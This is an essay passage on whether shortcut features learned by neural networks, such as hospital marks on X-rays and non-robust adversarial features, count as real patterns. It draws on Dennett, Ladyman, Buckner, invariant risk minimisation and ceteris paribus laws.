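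A more ambitious reply is that real patterns are more than regularities in data. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman ties them to generalisations that support both predictions and claims about what would happen if things were different. For example, Newton's law of gravitation implies that the Earth's orbit would be less stable without the Moon. He calls this modal structure. An arbitrary component of a dataset, such as the coin flips, has no such implications.

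In *Protecting rainforest realism*, a symposium by Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues (2010) on the book, P. Kyle Stanford objects that this explains very little. He argues that calling a regularity modal just means that it would persist in untested circumstances, which restates the success of the predictions. His target is the claim that modal structure explains why theories predict new phenomena, but the objection also matters here, because knowing that a projectible pattern would hold elsewhere doesn't help anyone find out whether the hospital mark is one.

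Requiring a pattern to support true claims about what would have happened in other circumstances doesn't exclude shortcuts either. If a Mount Sinai patient had gone to the other hospital, the X-ray would have had a different mark, and the network would probably have predicted a different risk of pneumonia. That claim is true, but it is about the hospitals and the network, not the patient's lungs.

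Ladyman and Ross might do best to accept that the mark is a real pattern and dispute only its extent, which they can describe with their term "indexical redundancy". A pattern has high indexical redundancy if observers can measure it fully from many different places, so that most observers learn nothing new from most measurements. Ladyman also holds that every generalisation used in science breaks down somewhere, so a limited extent can't by itself make a pattern unreal. On this view, "the mark goes with pneumonia" is incomplete without "in X-rays pooled from these two hospitals", much as "the sea is 150 metres higher" is incomplete without a location.

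## Artifacts, signal and noise

Image classifiers use some features that people can see once someone points them out, such as the copyright tag in a horse picture. They also use features that people cannot see even when told about them, and some of these help the classifiers label new pictures correctly.

Researchers came across such features through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. In a case that Buckner reproduces, a network recognised a panda in a picture, but labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to notice. A picture altered to fool one network often fools others in the same way, including networks trained on different data. Many researchers first thought that networks made such mistakes because they had fitted noise in their training pictures, but noise peculiar to one training set could hardly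 explain why networks trained on other data make the same mistakes.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations change features that really do predict the label. In their definition, a feature is a function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. If y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, the feature is useful if

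E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E stands for the average over pictures. A useful feature is robust if it still goes with the label after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ that the rules allow:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A feature can be useful without being robust if it adds up many faint signals. Goh (2019) calls such a feature an ensemble in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Suppose a picture consists of 3,000 numbers that vary independently, and each predicts the class correctly 51.6% of the time. Their sum predicts it correctly 98.6% of the time. An adversary who shifts every number the wrong way by 8% of its standard deviation makes the sum wrong 98.6% of the time.

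Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks learn such features from real pictures by altering the training pictures of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They changed each picture just enough for a trained network to put it in a class they had chosen, then labelled it with that class. In one version they always chose the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". A second network trained on these pictures labelled 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The new labels all look wrong to a person, and a network that learned from what people see would have called ordinary cats deer. When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the second network labelled 63.3% correctly.

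With the same kind of code as for SNLI's labels, the answers of the network with 43.7% accuracy save about 0.55 bits per label on ordinary pictures. The invisible features are therefore a real pattern in CIFAR-10 by Dennett's criterion.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove these features. They started with an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on pictures altered to fool it. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original, then gave it the original's label. The new pictures should contain mainly features that the adversarially trained network uses. As a control, they made another set the same way with an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the usual test pictures, before and after attacks of two strengths.

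| Training | No attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary, on pictures made with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures made with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

So changing only the training pictures made a network much harder to fool. Buckner adds that removing the non-robust features reduced accuracy on natural pictures. It is doubtful that this removal explains the whole loss, because accuracy fell nearly as far after training on the control pictures, which were meant to keep those features. The smaller drop after adversarial training on the original pictures is better evidence that making a network robust lowers its accuracy somewhat.

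### Features and bugs

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to reply. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that every replication attempt succeeded, including those by two researchers who had been sceptical.

The altered pictures might also have contained faint traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh tested this by training a linear classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the random labels, it scored 23.5% on ordinary pictures, so such traces explain part of the random-label result. After training on the shifted labels, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% from the shifted labels is therefore the more trustworthy of the two headline figures.

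In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the second network was indirectly copying the first. He trained a network until it was right on about 63% of pictures, then kept only the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, unaltered and labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these alone was right on 49.7% of the test pictures. He also used a network that recognised handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes as digits. A new network trained on the clothes with those labels recognised 91% of real digits.

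Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that copying can pass on useful features only if the first network had some. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a picture of a horse on grass as a frog, and a second network can learn from this mistake that green goes with frogs. Their reply seems right, because although Wallace explains how the information reached the second network, that information could help with ordinary pictures only if it was true of them.

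Some adversarial examples contain no such information. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered pictures so that they fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time but newly trained networks only 0.8% of the time. Pictures altered in the usual way fooled newly trained networks 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his pictures, the second network was right on 2.5% of ordinary pictures. On 75.9% it gave the next class on the list, such as deer for a cat, as it had been trained to do.

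Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that both kinds are common. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. They counted an alteration as using a feature of the data if it changed the four networks' combined answer about as much as swapping in a picture of the other class would, and as a bug in one network if the answer hardly changed. Bugs made up a sizable share of the successful weak attacks, while most stronger attacks used features. They also found that the supposedly robust training pictures still contain non-robust features, which helps explain why those pictures protect a network less than adversarial training does.

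However, the five networks had the same design, so they could share a peculiarity that a different kind of learner would lack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared training methods. Non-robust features worked well for networks trained with labels but were hardly usable in three methods that learn from images without labels, whereas robust features worked in all of them. The paper concludes that non-robust features are not truly useful. That goes too far, because they do predict labels on new CIFAR-10 images, even if some methods can't use them.

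These tests don't show whether the patterns predict anything outside CIFAR-10. The test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, so a trace of how people gathered the pictures or shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels would pass the same tests. Ilyas and colleagues got a higher score with shifted labels (64.4%) on nine groups of ImageNet classes, but they again tested on pictures from the same dataset.

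### Buckner's third category

Buckner argues that even if these features are not noise, they could be artifacts rather than signal. An artifact in his sense is useful for prediction, as signal is, but it comes from an interaction between the world and the way somebody records or processes it.

Lens flares are his simplest example. A flare in a photograph shows where the light source was and how bright it was, but its shape and colour depend as much on the lens. Another example comes from his cycling route in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a visual migraine, with a jagged arc spreading across his field of vision. He had no such migraines anywhere else in Germany, so the arc was a perfect sign of that forest on a sunny day, though nothing in the forest had that shape.

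The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what a learner does. A sum of sine waves can approximate a signal that jumps between two levels, but near the jump it overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without making it much smaller. The overshoot is therefore useful for locating the jump, though it is misleading about the signal's value there.

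Signal and artifacts can both shorten a description of the data, so Dennett's criterion cannot tell them apart.

Human eyesight cannot settle which features are real, because it misses some of them. Some birds have a fourth kind of colour receptor and may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people. Buckner thinks that neural networks might likewise detect real features that people cannot. He speculates that this helped AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. Discarding every feature that people find inscrutable could therefore mean missing discoveries.

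### Instrument, collection and learner

Artifacts can enter at different stages, and the stage determines what would make them change.

| Source | Example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | A lens flare | Using another lens |
| Data collection | "Nobody" as a sign of contradiction | Giving the writers other instructions |
| Learner | The Gibbs overshoot | Fitting the same data in another way |

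Some cues depend on more than one of these. Technicians' metal tokens and each hospital's image processing can reveal which hospital an X-ray came from. But in Zech and colleagues' collection, the hospital predicted pneumonia so well only because the researchers had pooled X-rays from hospitals with very different pneumonia rates.

An artifact of the learner need not be a pattern in the dataset. The overshoot is in the fitted curve but not in the signal, and Nakkiran's bugs are in one network. But one learner's output can become another's training data. In Wallace's pictures of clothes, the link between a dress and the digit 8 existed only because one network had created it, and it then became part of the dataset used to train the next network.

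Buckner suggests three ways to identify artifacts. One is to sort the features that networks use into types and trace what produces each type. This worked for the checkerboard patterns that image-generating networks used to leave in their pictures. Researchers traced them to the step size of one operation and changed the method to reduce them. For non-robust features, Buckner starts from Goh's work. Besides ensembles, Goh described features that mix a robust, useful feature with a useless, fragile one. Buckner sees little reason to keep these mixtures, since the useful part alone would predict better. They are also unlikely to explain the 43.7%, because the alterations would have flipped only the useless part, and the second network would have learned to associate the useful part with the wrong class. (Buckner describes Goh's ensembles as robust, but in Goh's construction they are not.)

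Buckner also suggests triangulation, which means analysing the same data with many different methods and trusting what they agree on. This can expose artifacts of the learner, although he notes that one has to know which settings to vary. It is much less effective against artifacts of data collection, because every method receives the same data.

The remaining suggestion is to test a pattern by intervention, which means removing it and checking whether the thing it appears in changes. Medication that stopped Buckner's migraine would remove the arc without changing the forest, so the arc is not a feature of the forest. This test is too strict on its own, because erasing the shadow from an X-ray does not cure pneumonia, yet the shadow is a good sign of it. Buckner allows that a weaker requirement might be enough for some sciences.

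### Does the purpose decide?

People often define artifacts as unintended or unwanted, so whether something counts as an artifact depends on someone's purpose. Buckner's example is the lens flares in J. J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film. The director wanted them, so they are not artifacts by that definition, though a viewer who mistook one for a phaser beam would still misread the scene. Whether the Gibbs overshoot is unwanted also depends on purpose, since it helps in finding a jump but interferes with measuring the jump's height.

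Machine learning researchers also have different purposes when they call a correlation spurious. A feature can be spurious under one of the four objections that Bell and Wang found in the literature but not under another. Non-robust features generalise to new CIFAR-10 pictures, but no human would use them. Whether they do harm depends partly on whether anyone will attack the model. Even relevance can depend on the available labels. Bell and Wang show an ImageNet picture of a person holding a fish, labelled "tench". Only the fish counts as relevant, because ImageNet has a class for tench but none for anglers.

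A correlation can also be unwanted even when it holds in the target domain. Much online abuse is aimed at minority groups, so comments that mention these groups are more likely to be abusive. Bell and Wang call this correlation true and stable, but a filter that relies on it will penalise harmless comments, including those from people saying they are gay.

One response is that the distinction between artifact and signal is not real. Two people can agree on everything about a flare, including its cause, and still disagree about whether it is an artifact, because they want different things from the photograph. Neither is wrong about the world. Bell and Wang similarly say that spuriousness is "rarely a property of the data itself". McAllister rejects any criterion of reality that depends on people's interests, so he would have to reject this one.

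The opposite response is that a purpose determines which question we ask, but not its answer. A hospital can decide whether it cares about next year's patients or about more files from an old collection. Once it has decided, the number of bits the file-size rule saves or wastes on those cases doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Neither does the rule's origin.

The second response is more convincing about where a pattern came from and where it holds. It does not settle whether a model should use the pattern, as the comment filter shows. People often use words like "artifact" and "spurious" without separating these questions. A lens maker testing a new coating might photograph the sun to study the flare, but the same flare would spoil the picture for an astronomer. In both cases, changing the lens would change the flare.

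## Invariance and independent evidence

Researchers can test whether a correlation is an artifact of the dataset by producing the data in a different way and checking whether the correlation persists.

### Relations that survive intervention

The philosopher James Woodward made this idea central to his account of causal explanation. In his sense, an intervention changes one thing without affecting the outcome by any other route. A relation is invariant if it holds under some range of interventions and other changes. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, so the relation between needle and storm does not hold under that intervention. Invariance comes in degrees, since a relation can hold under some changes and not others.

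For an X-ray, the most useful intervention is on the illness. If doctors cure a child's pneumonia, the shadow fades from later X-rays, but the hospital's mark still appears. This avoids the trouble with erasing the shadow itself.

Researchers cannot give children pneumonia to see how their X-rays change, but many datasets come from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed using the differences between environments in place of interventions. Their method, invariant causal prediction, assumes that the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same unless something changes how the outcome comes about. It tests every subset of the input variables and keeps those for which one regression fits all the environments, with the same spread of errors in each. The variables common to all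 these subsets are the candidate causes. Twenty variables already have about a million subsets, so the method cannot test every subset of an image's pixels.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a small example of what such a search looks for. A cause X₁ has variance σ². The outcome Y is X₁ plus noise, also of variance σ², and an effect X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. In one environment σ² is 10 and in the other it is 20. The best linear predictions of Y have these coefficients:

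| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause, X₁, is the same in both environments, but it is also by far the worst predictor. When σ² is 10, its average squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the regression on both variables. At any fixed precision, adding X₂ saves about 1.7 bits per case, so a compressor would use it. But if somebody sets X₂ to a million, the regression on both variables overestimates Y by about 900,000, while the regression on X₁ is unaffected. Invariance alone doesn't make a rule useful, though, because a rule that uses no inputs is also invariant, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out.

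### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to find invariant relations in pictures, so they built the coloured-digit benchmark that Marty and colleagues later adapted. The task is again to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

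If the two training environments are the same size, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time across them. A code based on colour needs 0.61 bits per label, and one based on shape needs 0.81. Both patterns are therefore real by Dennett's criterion, and colour saves more bits. In the test environment, the colour code needs 2.49 bits per label, while the shape code still needs 0.81.

The training data contain evidence that colour is an unreliable predictor, but shuffling the environments together removes that evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that shuffling "is something that we do, not something that Nature does for us."

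Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a way of representing the input for which the same classifier is the best one in every environment. In practice, it trains a network to minimise

Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇Rₑ(w · Φ)‖²],

where Φ is the score that the network gives a picture, Rₑ is its loss in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The gradient is with respect to w, at w = 1. It measures whether multiplying every score by a number slightly different from 1 would reduce the loss in that environment.

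Suppose the network predicts from colour and gives each prediction a probability of 85%. In the environment where colour is right 90% of the time, that probability is too low, and multiplying the network's scores (as log odds) by 1.27 would help. In the other environment, it is too high, and the best multiplier is 0.80. Both environments therefore add to the penalty. A network that predicts from shape with a probability of 75% needs no adjustment in either environment.

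| Training | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came close to the performance of the network without access to colour, although nobody had specified that colour was the problem. This was possible only because colour's reliability differed between the two training environments. If colour had been right 85% of the time in both, its relation to the label would have been as invariant as that of shape, and the penalty would not have discouraged its use. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that, for several training methods, adding an environment in which colour usually indicates the wrong label largely removes the failure in the reversed test environment. The practical penalty also has its own faults. In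 *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), it failed most clearly on versions of the task in which colour was the invariant feature.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

On more realistic pictures, the advantage over ordinary training mostly disappeared. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven image collections, each divided into environments. The researchers held out one environment at a time and trained on the others. They compared nine methods, all given the same opportunities for tuning, and trained 45,900 networks in total. In the held-out environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. On Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, ordinary training scored 47.2% and IRM 47.9%.

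These scores come from choosing each method's settings on spare pictures from the training environments. Tuned this way, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0% on the coloured digits, averaged over the three choices of held-out environment. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using pictures from the held-out environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM could ignore colour with the right settings, but tuning on the spare pictures did not find those settings. In the two training environments that Arjovsky and colleagues used, a network that relies on colour scores better on spare pictures than one that relies on shape.

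One reply is that most of DomainBed does not test for shortcuts. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that, apart from the coloured digits, DomainBed's datasets do not deliberately include spurious correlations. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* proposes that, in a fair test, the correlation must reverse or become much weaker in the new environment. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many widely used benchmarks do not meet such a condition. On these benchmarks, the models that do best in the training environments also tend to do best in new ones, which should not happen if the differences between models come from shortcuts that fail in the new environments.

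This reply explains the results but leaves open how often harmful reversals occur outside specially made tests. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found evidence of such reversals within the standard benchmarks. They searched the test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy in the training environments did worse. Some groups contained more than half of the test set. Such a search could find some groups by chance, but chance would be unlikely to produce groups this large whose examples also share a meaning.

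*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that, on medical data with artificial shifts, domain generalization methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the spurious correlation was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than ordinary training on data without the added correlation.

### Do causal features carry over better?

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested the underlying idea more directly, without relying on an algorithm to find the causes. For 16 prediction tasks, on topics such as income, voting and illness, they used existing research to sort the input variables by their causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causes, obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes and its treatment can also affect weight, and high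 blood pressure as an effect. They then trained models on different sets of variables and tested them on new groups of people, which for diabetes meant people of another race.

Models that used all the variables were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both on familiar groups and on new ones, allowing for statistical error. In 7 tasks, models restricted to the clearest causes did little more than give the most common answer. In one of these, predicting deaths in hospital, the restricted model lost less accuracy on new patients than the full one did, but only because it always gave the same answer. Adding variables affected by the outcome to the causal ones improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks where the researchers could test this. IRM and four similar methods never beat standard models that used the arguably causal variables.

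Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that many of the supposed causes were not stable. In the income task, the relation between income and variables such as place of birth or race varied a lot between groups. Many variables that Nastl and Hardt had not counted as causes kept nearly the same relation to income, so it is not surprising that adding them helped. In an artificial example, the extra variables' effect on the outcome reversed in the test data, and the model that used only the cause did better. If the extra variables contribute a variance of v, leaving them out adds v to the squared error, while using them after the reversal adds 4v.

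The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't depend on the extra variables being "non-causal", since the equation that generates the outcome includes them along with the cause. The example therefore shows that unstable variables are risky, whatever their causal role. Also, if we reject a variable as a cause because its relation to the outcome changed, no evidence could refute the claim that causes transfer well. Machlanski and colleagues make a better point about missing variables. Under the theory, relations should be stable given all the causes, but a survey rarely records all of them.

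*When Shifts Happen*, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, develops this explanation. A hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome can differ between environments. An input that does not cause the outcome may still carry information about the hidden variable, so including it can make the relation between the inputs and the outcome more stable. In the paper's comparison, a boosted-tree model averaged 69.9% in new environments when given only the causes and 77.0% when given all the variables.

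These replies are compatible with the conclusions of Nastl and Hardt, who accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions hold in common datasets. The theory guarantees the smallest possible error in the worst environment when interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily large, but most new groups of people are not the worst case. A causal relation can also depend on its setting. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes helped pupils in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

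Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, worked out when causal knowledge helps someone who has a few labelled examples from the target domain. Their example is predicting skin cancer in a new population with a different range of skin tones. The causes of the cancer should still predict it. One symptom depends on skin tone and may be misleading, but another may be as informative as before. Ignoring both symptoms is safe but may discard useful information, and a few labelled cases from the new population can show whether to keep the second.

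For linear regression, they proved that any algorithm needs a number of new cases proportional to 1/Δ to choose reliably between two such models, where Δ is the difference between their squared errors in the new population. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

The evidence supports using invariance as a reason to trust a pattern, but not as the definition of a pattern of the world. Symptoms can be good signs of an illness even if their relation to it varies between populations. A relation can also hold in every available environment because the same people, or people with the same habits, collected all the data. For example, the word "nobody" is a sign of contradiction in sentences by many different writers.

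### Several kinds of measurement

Ladyman gives a second reason to look beyond one dataset. He holds that scientists' commitment to an object depends on triangulation, meaning that a theory should have support from several independent lines of evidence and that a real object can be detected in more than one way. Physicists who had doubted that atoms exist accepted them after Jean Perrin and others used very different methods to calculate the number of atoms in a given amount of matter and got matching results. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain rocks and fossils, and accepted them after finding magnetic patterns on the ocean floor.

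Dennett's examples lack this feature. The bars in his frames exist only in the dots. His other main example is the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off and shapes called gliders seem to move across it. As Ladyman points out, we can detect a glider only in that grid. Pneumonia, by contrast, affects a patient's temperature, breathing and blood as well as the X-ray.

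A second kind of measurement helps expose errors in the first. If a scratch on a detector looks like a shadow on the lung, a blood test will not confirm it. But measuring the same patients another way does not remove a bias in how they entered the dataset, so triangulation needs patients selected in different ways as well as different instruments. In Zech and colleagues' collection, patients from Mount Sinai probably had pneumonia more often than those from the other hospital system, so blood test results might well have correlated with the hospital's mark too. Similarly, the two unrelated traits in the clinic's records would remain correlated however many ways the clinic measured them.

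### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical version of a related idea. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. A latent Λ is natural over two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
2. Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to determine Λ.

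The conditions can hold approximately. For redundancy, this means that little uncertainty about Λ remains after seeing either observation, say a few hundredths of a bit. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Measuring any sizeable part of the gas reveals the temperature, and once we know it, the exact state of one part doesn't help predict the exact state of another part some distance away.

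Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from any latent with which Bob fully explains the connection between the observations. By redundancy, X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information in Alice's latent. By mediation, Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, including the information in Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice is guaranteed to be able to calculate hers only if she can do so from each of them alone.

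A hospital's mark on its X-rays can meet both conditions, so a pattern that different minds must share can still be an artifact of how the data was collected. Suppose a collector picks one of two hospitals by tossing a coin and takes X-rays of two unrelated patients there. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from a single X-ray more than 99.9% of the time, which leaves at most 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the hospital. Given the hospital, one patient's X-ray reveals almost nothing about the other's. The hospital is therefore a natural latent over the two X-rays, much as temperature is over two parts of a gas.

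The hospital no longer meets the mediation condition when we use two halves of a single X-ray, because the halves also share the patient's size and sex. But either half would still reveal the hospital, so by the same theorem any full explanation of what the halves have in common must include the hospital.

A writer's habit can also be approximately a natural latent over large batches of text, though one sentence is too little to reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After 1,000 flips, on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about which side will be in the majority in the next 1,000. The same calculation applies to a writer who uses "not" in an unknown share of contradictions. Each batch of 1,000 gives nearly the same estimate of that share, and the batches are independent given the share, so the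 share approximately meets both conditions for a natural latent over the two batches.

Both results describe something real, since hospitals and writing habits do exist. But the theorem does not address whether the hospital's link with pneumonia, or the word's link with contradiction, will hold in other data. It also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observations. If both learned those probabilities from the same biased sample, the theorem guarantees that they can translate each other's concepts, including any that describe the bias.

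The conditions are more useful if the observations were collected separately. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are X-rays of the same patient from two hospitals, each chosen at random from a long list. The second X-ray gives no information about the hospital's mark on the first, so the mark fails the redundancy condition. The patient's heart size could still pass. Likewise, one writer's habit fails if the two batches of text come from different writers, but a habit that both writers picked up from the same instructions can pass.

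### When learners agree

Wentworth and Lorell mention evidence that separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal representations. Whether this agreement is a sign that the networks have found something real in the world depends on where their data come from. Physicists treated agreement as such a sign when different methods gave the same number of atoms.

Networks trained on the coloured digits clearly agreed on a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues repeated ordinary training ten times, and accuracy in the test environment averaged 17.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A network that used shape would have scored up to 75%, and one that guessed would have scored 50%, so all ten must have relied mainly on colour. Any two networks that are each wrong on about 83% of the pictures must both be wrong on at least 66% of them, and they must give the same wrong answer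 on those because there are only two possible answers. Networks with different designs can also agree on a shortcut. All four image networks in Shah and colleagues' experiment used the handwritten digit and ignored the vehicle. Adversarial examples made to fool one network also often fool others.

As with Buckner's comparison of methods on the same data, such agreement can rule out a peculiarity of one learner but is much weaker evidence about the target domain. A simple calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose there is an even chance that a cue predicts illness in the target domain. If it does, every dataset will show the correlation. If it does not, each dataset has a 10% chance of showing it anyway because of how people collected the data. Finding the cue in one dataset raises the probability that it holds in the target domain from 50% to

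0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

If ten networks trained on that dataset all find the cue, the probability is still 91%, because they would all find it in either case. If three datasets with independent biases all show the cue, the probability rises to 99.9%. But if the three share the bias, because the same hospital supplied them or their writers followed the same instructions, the probability stays at 91%, no matter how many networks find the cue.

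The fact that two datasets have different names is weak evidence that they are independent, especially if they are large collections that draw on the same web pages. SNLI and MultiNLI come from much the same writing task, and even sentences written by GPT-4 shared many of SNLI's patterns. Networks trained separately on DeGrave and colleagues' two X-ray collections could both have learned to use the patients' positions, and their diagnoses would then have agreed without being based on the lungs.

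## Regularities that hold only within a domain

Boyle's law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. At a fixed temperature, halving the volume doubles the pressure. The law fails in a highly compressed gas, but nobody concludes that it was an illusion. Biology, economics and chemistry are full of generalisations with similar limits, and someone defending shortcuts can argue from them:

1. Boyle's law fails outside a limited domain, yet it is a real pattern.
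2. So failing somewhere is not enough to make a pattern unreal.
3. The usual objection to counting a hospital's mark on X-rays as a real sign of pneumonia is that it fails elsewhere.
4. So the usual objection does not show that the pattern is unreal.

This is a stronger defence than saying that shortcuts compress their datasets, because it also meets Ladyman and Ross's requirement that real patterns be projectible. The mark remains predictive in more X-rays pooled in the same way, much as Boyle's law holds for more gases at ordinary pressures. The first premise is hard to reject without giving up most of science. So if shortcuts differ from laws, it must be for some reason other than that they fail outside their domain.

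### Gliders, gases and pendulums

Dennett faced a version of this issue in the Game of Life, which is played on a grid where each cell has eight neighbours. At the next step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. Under this rule, which has no exceptions, a five-cell glider returns to the same shape after four steps, one cell further along the diagonal.

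The generalisation that gliders move diagonally has exceptions. A stray cell can break a glider up, and a shape called an eater destroys one in four steps, so Dennett thinks generalisations about gliders need a clause such as "provided nothing encroaches". He accepts the risk of error because they can save an enormous amount of calculation. His extreme example is a computer that plays chess against itself, built from gliders and other shapes and covering about ten trillion cells. Someone who recognises it can predict what it will do by looking for a good chess move, though debris may wreck the machine before it finishes the game.

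Ladyman holds that what exists for any science depends on domain and scale. Boyle's law holds only approximately, and only if the volume changes slowly. If a few particles are spread through a vast space, there is no gas for the law to describe, though the particles still exist. A pendulum follows the regular motion described in physics textbooks only approximately, only for a time and only in some of its movements. There is no chemistry at temperatures too high for nuclei to keep their outer electrons.

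Ladyman quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who defined a particle as a body so small that the distances between its parts don't matter for the purposes of the investigation. A planet can therefore count as a particle for someone calculating its orbit. Ladyman does not conclude from this that people can choose any ontology they like. Whether a simplification achieves what the purpose requires still depends on the world. For example, classical mechanics is useless for describing electrons.

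### False or trivial

Philosophers call generalisations like these ceteris paribus laws, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, give the example that if demand for a product rises while supply stays constant, its price rises. Taken literally, this is false, because sellers may not know that demand has risen, or a natural disaster may disrupt the market. No finite list of exceptions seems to be complete. Adding "unless something interferes" covers them all, but the law may then mean only that the price will rise unless it doesn't. Such laws therefore seem to be either false or trivial, a dilemma the philosopher Marc Lange posed in 1993.

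Fodor (1974) thought that the laws of sciences other than basic physics have exceptions, even when they are stated with the word "all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes his later attempt to specify what such laws leave out. A psychological state, such as wanting a drink, always occurs through some physical state of the brain. Fodor calls a further condition a completer if it and that brain state together guarantee the predicted behaviour, but neither does alone. Psychologists cannot list the completers in their own vocabulary, but neuroscientists might be able to in theirs.

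Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compared the ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") clause to a cheque, because anyone who states a law with this clause promises that some independent factor explains each exception. Earman and Roberts replied with the supposed law that, ceteris paribus, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A wooden ball does not conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and we can check that structure independently. The supposed law therefore meets Pietroski and Rey's condition, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity.

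The criterion would also accept the supposed law that, ceteris paribus, patients whose X-rays have the Mount Sinai hospital mark have pneumonia. About two thirds of the Mount Sinai X-rays in Zech and colleagues' collection are exceptions. But each healthy patient is healthy for some reason that a doctor could in principle confirm, so the criterion is too lenient to separate laws from shortcuts.

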